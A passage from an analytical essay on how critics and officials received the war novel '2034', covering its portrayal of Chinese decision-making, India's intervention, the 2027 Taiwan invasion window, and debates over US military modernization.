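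Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, described the aim as deterring adversaries from considering the use of nuclear weapons in a regional war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) raises the possibility that Washington will rely more on threats to start a nuclear war. Neither official made clear whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear conflict or to respond to one.

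Colby is counting on a kind of control that Stavridis finds very difficult to see. No two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other, so neither man can cite a case that would settle the matter.

### Who decides in Beijing and Washington

Brazil found the slide toward destruction convincing but thought the novel made mistakes about Beijing that a graduate student in China studies could have corrected. Admiral Lin Bao has both American and Chinese citizenship, although Beijing does not tolerate dual citizenship even among ordinary people. State security agents murder a senior official in a hotel room, whereas Brazil says the party purges and imprisons leaders who fall from favor. A member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, sends the order to attack the American homeland directly to Lin Bao. Brazil says such an order should go through the Central Military Commission,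 which controls the armed forces.

The mistake about the order matters most because attacking American cities is the gravest decision anyone in Beijing makes in the novel. Readers see the decision pass from one man to another, with no sign of the institution that should handle it. This makes the novel a poor guide to how China would decide, which is awkward because Stavridis was urging Americans to understand China better. Brazil's correction does not show that China would hold back, however, since the real process might produce the same decision.

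The Strategist's reviewer noticed an even larger gap in the novel, the absence of the Communist Party's general secretary, who normally chairs the Central Military Commission and would play a key role in any crisis. The reviewer also expected one of the two countries' leaders to use the hot line, which neither does, but conceded that this might reflect how poorly the two governments communicate in reality. The Pentagon's 2022 review supports that explanation, reporting little progress with China on crisis communication despite consistent American efforts.

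The novel's portrayal of Washington is more convincing, at least in its small details. Stavridis served six tours in the Pentagon and one on the National Security Council staff, but had no comparable experience of Beijing. He told the Carnegie Council audience that large decisions often depend on something as minor as who missed a meeting.

### India as peacemaker

India's intervention drew more objections than any other part of the ending. Fukuyama finds it less plausible than the opening because it depends on military power that nobody foresaw. Woodson calls it "magical third-party intervention" and complains that the United States and China never have to solve the hardest problem, which is how two nuclear powers stop fighting. Conaway's joke that the war ends with "a stern talking-to from India" is unfair, because India intervenes by force, but he reasonably complains that the book barely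 explains India's rise.

Stavridis mentioned India's population, its democracy, and its links to the West through its colonial past and the English language to the Carnegie Council audience. These are good reasons to expect India to matter in this century, but they do not explain how it could stop the war in the novel. The links to the West might even count against it in Beijing. India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and lost soldiers in a clash there in 2020, so Chinese leaders would have trouble seeing India as neutral. After the sinking of the *Zheng He*, they might conclude that they had a second nuclear-armed enemy.

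India's diplomacy is easier to accept than its attack. A White House official's uncle is an Indian admiral, and the two become a private channel between their governments. Stavridis thought events could "very possibly" have turned out worse without it. An outside power can also give leaders a way to stop without appearing to surrender to each other, which would help a president whose greatest fear is looking weak. The ending might have been more believable if it had relied on Indian diplomacy and left out the attack.

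Jacobsen considers the intervention a deus ex machina, but he allows that it reminds readers that other countries have their own interests. He also suspects the authors' difficulty in finding a way out may be the message. If so, the ending works better as a warning than as a forecast.

### The portrayal of the dead

Nelson gives examples of how remote the human toll feels. The nationwide power failure passes in a few flat sentences, the refugee camps "feel all too imaginary", and the detail that best conveys life after the war is a character wondering whether he will be able to buy toothpaste in America. Conaway compares the destruction of San Diego and Shanghai to a war game, and Brazil calls the human toll a backdrop. Lynch and Morrison disagree, citing "haunting images" of refugees fleeing nuclear wastelands.

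Jacobsen quotes a passage that supports Nelson. Near the end of the novel, a remorseful character decides that the war's greatest harm was not the loss of life but "the sacrifice of America itself, the idea of it". Ackerman has said that his characters do not speak for him, but it is strange to give that thought so much weight after tens of millions of deaths.

Heidi Hart, a self-described pacifist who reviewed the novel for Consequence Forum, finds its human details compelling in the way a Spielberg scene is. But she objects that the book is nostalgic for "the epic movie version" of war, which risks sentimentalizing war and even making it seem justified. A reader moved by the pilot's last flight to Shanghai could come away admiring him more than fearing the war.

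Farwell, who focused on the novel's leaders rather than its victims, praised Ackerman and Stavridis for showing how people who misread each other stumble into disaster, as he believes Europe's leaders did in 1914. He also liked that their main characters are neither wholly good nor wholly bad. He says he knows Stavridis and his view of the world, which may have made him more favorable to the book. His praise is compatible with Nelson's criticism, since a novel can show convincingly how leaders blunder without adequately showing how everyone else suffers.

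*Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* also focus mostly on officials and airmen and show little of the dead, so a warning can still be effective when it keeps the victims at a distance. But both end without comfort, whereas Nelson found the fates of the main characters in *2034* "more satisfying than distressing".

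## How the book was used in debates on Taiwan and US military modernization

*2034* went on sale on March 9, 2021. That day, Admiral Philip Davidson, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years." The timing was a coincidence, since Stavridis told the Carnegie Council audience that he and Ackerman had written the book more than a year before. But within weeks Stavridis cited the testimony to explain why the novel mattered, and reviewers soon did the same.

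### Davidson's six years

Davidson was answering Senator Dan Sullivan, who had listed China's recent behavior, from Hong Kong to the Indian border, and asked how it affected his timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson spoke of a threat in his answer but did not predict an invasion or name the year 2027. Other people soon added both. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that he had said China could invade within six years. The Strategist's reviewer wrote that China could try to take the island "as early as 2027". Stavridis went further and told his audience that Davidson had testified to a possible invasion "without any qualification".

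Given his wording, Davidson will have been right about the threat if China gains the ability to take Taiwan by 2027 but does not try, even though people who took him to be forecasting an invasion will have been wrong.

Davidson also had a budget to defend. Minutes earlier, he had told Sullivan that he needed the full $4.6 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a program to strengthen US forces in the region. Beijing accused him of hyping the threat to inflate defense spending. A commander who wants money has a reason to stress danger, but Davidson's requests were specific. He wanted missile defenses for Guam, forces spread over more bases, and exercises in which troops might lose some of their cyber connections, a mild version of the cyberattack in the novel.

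Stavridis told Gardels that people should listen closely to Davidson, who had seen the best intelligence. The Strategist's reviewer wrote that the novel's scenario "lends credence to recent calls" for stronger US forces in the region. Together these arguments are circular. Davidson's testimony makes the novel look more realistic, and the novel then makes requests like his look more urgent, although nobody has added any evidence.

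The testimony and the novel also concern different wars. The war in *2034* begins with a trawler in the South China Sea, and China invades Taiwan only after sinking most of the Seventh Fleet. Lynch and Morrison valued the book for this because they thought Americans too often assume that a war would start predictably, probably over Taiwan, and would benefit from imagining other beginnings. Gardels described the seizure of Taiwan as the core of the plot, but Lynch and Morrison's reading fits the story better. It also matters in practice, because a force designed to stop an invasion fleet might be little help to three destroyers surrounded near Mischief Reef.

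### Arming Taiwan

Stavridis wanted to make Taiwan harder to invade. He told Gardels to think of the island as a porcupine that could not defeat the Chinese dragon but "could be very hard to digest". He proposed giving Taiwan offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, advanced missile defenses, antisubmarine technology, fighter aircraft, better intelligence and joint training. He also wanted Washington to tell Beijing bluntly that an invasion would bring a diplomatic and economic response, and possibly a military one. When Gardels asked whether the United States should go to war for Taiwan, Stavridis did not say yes or no.

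Global Taiwan Institute's *US INDOPACOM Commanders Express Concerns for the Defense of Taiwan* (2021) records that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, also supported arms sales to make the island "indigestible". The idea predates the novel. William Murray of the Naval War College proposed a porcupine strategy in 2008, in which Taiwan would rely less on ships and jets, which Chinese missiles could destroy early, and more on weapons that could survive the first attack. The fighter aircraft on Stavridis's list do not fit this strategy well.

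The novel supports the general idea better than it supports the list. In *2034*, Taiwan falls because American forces cannot locate the invaders, which is a good reason for Taiwan to have weapons it can use without American help. But those weapons would have to work during a cyberattack, and advanced missile defenses and shared intelligence depend on networks.

Gardels raised the concern that if Beijing thinks the military balance favors it and expects the West to build up its defenses, it has a reason to strike before the buildup is complete. Stavridis agreed, and said that Davidson had laid out the same reasoning. This reasoning supports delivering weapons quickly, but it also makes the novel's date for the war look late, since China in *2034* waits until it has a decisive technological lead.

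As of October 2026, a large part of the US arming of Taiwan was on hold. President Trump had held off approving an arms package worth about $14 billion since his trip to Beijing in May, and had called it a "negotiating chip", according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### The case that war is avoidable

Charles Krulak, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, and Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, discussed the novel in an August 2021 commentary in The Japan Times. They placed it in a "growing chorus" of warnings that a clash between a rising power and a ruling one is almost unavoidable. Graham Allison of Harvard calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of a rising Athens. Krulak and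 Friedman objected to these warnings, noting that the United States had overtaken Britain without a war.

They gave four reasons why the United States and China could do the same. A direct war would quickly turn nuclear, so the two would be more likely to back opposite sides in somebody else's conflict. China plans for the long term and would not match American aircraft and large ships for decades, if ever. It was already gaining influence peacefully, partly by financing infrastructure abroad. The two countries had also traded about $650 billion in 2020.

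Stavridis offered the novel as a warning about a war that people could prevent, so Krulak and Friedman were partly answering a claim he did not make. Their nuclear argument can also support the opposite conclusion because, as Fukuyama pointed out, a Chinese leader who thinks Washington fears a general war may feel freer to sink three ships. Krulak and Friedman also conceded that cyberattacks on command and control could force leaders into bad decisions, which is close to the novel's plot.

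Their best point is about how the US military plans for war. They argued that it prepares for the worst case and had become fixated on a direct conflict with China, which raised the risk that another threat would take it by surprise. They noted that weaker opponents using unconventional methods had caused the most trouble since the Korean War. A vivid novel about the worst case could strengthen that fixation.

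### The 2027 date in 2026

American officials still use the "Davidson window", as the six years came to be known, but mostly as a deadline for being ready. The date gained authority in 2023, when William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had ordered China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, although such an order is not a decision to attack. In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies also said that Chinese officials see a high risk that an amphibious invasion would fail, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

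By October, officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They said Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left the Central Military Commission with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. One official said 2028 would become riskier if the ruling party won again.

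Military commanders differ on how much the 2027 date matters. General Ronald Clark, who leads US Army Pacific, said in October that his forces still had to be ready by then, Radio Free Asia (2026) reported. Clark has a personal connection to the date because, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), he was Davidson's chief of staff and helped prepare the testimony. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, said on December 5 that he avoids treating 2027 as a deadline because his forces must be ready every day. But he also said that China's confidence was increasing, Altman reported in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (2026).

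Altman (2026), in *'Davidson Window' Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*, quotes Davidson as saying he hopes he was wrong, because that would mean the measures he and others recommended had been effective. New American missile deployments in the Philippines and Japan's doubling of its defense spending may have made Beijing more cautious, but the officials who spoke to Reuters gave Chinese purges and a Taiwanese election as the main reasons. Peace in 2027 would not show which of these factors had prevented a war, so it would not be enough to prove that the recommended measures had worked.

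In a 2021 review for the Naval Historical Foundation, Steve Ryan suggested an even earlier date, writing that the attack "may very well be 2025, not 2034, or 2039". No attack came in 2025, and one of the officials said China's exercises that year were smaller and less threatening than in the previous several years.

### What the US military should change

Readers of *2034* mostly agreed that the US military should change, but they disagreed about how. The Strategist's reviewer thought the book supported a stronger force in the Indo-Pacific. Conaway took its message to be that the country should "perhaps invest more in the Navy". The plot is weak support for buying more ships, because China sinks most of a fleet after crippling its electronics, and a bigger fleet with the same flaw would only give China more ships to sink.

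Nelson's review points toward keeping simple weapons as backups, or toward sailing fewer provocative patrols. Lynch and Morrison preferred improving security to relying less on technology, and they wanted the military to update its systems, training and expectations of how wars will be fought. They also cited studies arguing that the United States prioritizes its lead in traditional weapons over newer technologies that will probably matter more. A ship could have both well-protected networks and a gun that sailors can aim by hand, but the gun could not replace the networks because it would not stop many modern missiles.

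Parts of the novel support sailing fewer patrols, which would change US operations rather than purchases. Urban quotes a line comparing the patrols to "driving donuts through your neighbor's prized front lawn" and an Indian mediator who asks whether freedom of navigation was worth the blood and treasure. But in the novel China has planned the ambush, so canceling one patrol might only have delayed it. Ending the patrols would also weaken America's challenge to China's claims.

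Stavridis made more proposals than any reviewer. He predicted that the United States would have a separate Cyber Force by 2034, and compared it to the Air Force, which the older services resisted because they thought they could handle aviation themselves. He had called for one in 2014 in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, and the novel brought the proposal to a new audience. He told Gardels that the government should also spend more on basic research, support new master's programs in computer science, artificial intelligence and quantum computing, and encourage companies to work with the military.

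He did not think defense would be enough. With perhaps 40 billion devices connected to the internet, he told the Carnegie Council audience, "we are not going to be able to defend it". China therefore had to know that shutting down the American power grid would bring a response. He made the same argument about undersea cables, which are few and very hard to protect. But such a threat deters only if the attacker believes the victim will still be able to respond. In *2034* the Americans cannot launch a cyberattack of their own, so even a policy of deterrence would require them to defend the weapons they planned to retaliate with.

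Stavridis also wanted to limit offensive cyber weapons. At the NTI seminar he criticized the US government for refusing to negotiate such limits and said "we should have started five years ago." He recommended agreeing on a position with the Europeans before approaching Russia and China. Any treaty would face the problem Chan raised, that nobody can reliably measure cyber capabilities.

His proposals do not depend on the novel's war being likely. In GZERO Media's *How a US-China War Could Happen*, he told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that the United States still had military superiority and would "in all probability" keep its edge, but that he was worried enough about losing it to write a book.

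The Lowy Institute's reviewer thought domestic politics was a more likely source of Washington's anxiety about China than technical inferiority. The reviewer said American policy in the region had made little progress in ten years, partly because changes of president kept interrupting it. The delayed arms package for Taiwan fits this view, since a political decision is holding it up.

### Comparisons with other war novels

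Readers may have drawn such different lessons from *2034* because it shows a failure without showing what would have prevented it. Stavridis named *The Third World War: August 1985* (1978), by the retired British general Sir John Hackett, among the works he had in mind when he conceived the novel. In Hackett's book, NATO stops a Soviet invasion of West Germany largely because its members have strengthened their conventional forces in time, so readers could easily see what he wanted governments to spend money on. In *2034*, the United States has neglected many things at once, and the story does not show which of them mattered most.

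Ryan calls Hackett's ending "more comforting", and he imagines a version of *2034* in which China's gamble fails as Argentina's did in the Falklands in 1982. Hackett's nuclear war also seems too tidy, because it stops after destroying Birmingham and Minsk. Reviewers found the same weakness on a larger scale in *2034*.

Lynch and Morrison thought the biggest advantage of *2034* over *Ghost Fleet*, the 2015 novel by P.W. Singer and August Cole, was that the Americans make no comeback. They also thought it handled strategy and senior leaders' decision-making better. In Hector Bywater's 1925 novel, the Americans recover from a surprise attack and win, so if Japan's high command read it, they went to war even though Japan loses in the story.

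### Usefulness to officers and decision-makers

Urban judges the novel against three weaknesses that the strategist Lawrence Freedman identifies in such fiction in *The Future of War* (2017). Writers want the good guys to win, they imagine a knockout blow when real wars usually drag on, and they prefer a sweeping thriller plot to focused analysis. Urban thinks *2034* avoids the first weakness because it ends in catastrophe, and the second because tensions build steadily. But she thinks it covers too many trends and technologies to be focused, and concludes that it is "unlikely to be of real value to decisionmakers".

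She is right about the wish for victory but too generous about the knockout blow. China wins two battles by surprise and destroys most of a fleet in one of them. The novel still partly escapes Freedman's criticism because the blow does not end the war. Beijing expects the Americans to give way, but they turn to nuclear weapons.

The lack of focus in *2034* matters less if officers use the book for discussion than if they use it to choose weapons, which nobody should do. Nagl, who was a visiting professor at the US Army War College, wanted every American officer to read it and thought it would make "a terrific book" for a professional development session. He suggested reading it alongside *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels, which he describes as arguing that the United States is vulnerable to indirect attack. Officers in such a session can also learn by finding the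 mistakes in the plot.

Fukuyama wants civilians to have the same discussion. During the Cold War, he writes, strategists worked through well-known scenarios such as a Soviet grab for Berlin or Hamburg. This led to investments in conventional forces that made rapid escalation less likely, and presidents and their civilian staffs understood the scenarios well enough to challenge military planners. He is not sure that their successors understand a war in Asia as well, and thinks a novel may help more than "any number of academic articles". He uses the novel this way in his own essay, taking one event from the plot, the sinking of three destroyers, and asking what each government would fear next. Urban found this kind of focused analysis lacking in the novel itself.

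The novel still has admirers in military education. The Institute for Future Conflict's *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), an October reading list from the US Air Force Academy, opens by recommending *2034* and its sequels, *2054* and *2084*. Matt Gallagher, the novelist who compiled the list, calls them the "gold standard of the genre", though this is his own view, not official policy. He reports that cadets enjoyed *White Sun War*, a novel about Taiwan by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, but does not say whether any have read *2034*.

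Policy organizations also took an interest in the novel. CSPC's *Thinking About a Next World War* announced an event with Ackerman and Stavridis, and NTI held its seminar with Stavridis. But neither Stavridis nor any of these reviewers and officials credits the novel with changing a budget, a war plan or a weapons program. Such influence would be hard to trace because the main proposals people attached to the book predated it. Nagl thought the novel was especially important in 2021 because he expected substantial cuts to the defense budget. That December, Congress authorized about $25 billion more than President Biden had requested, but it had many other reasons to do so.
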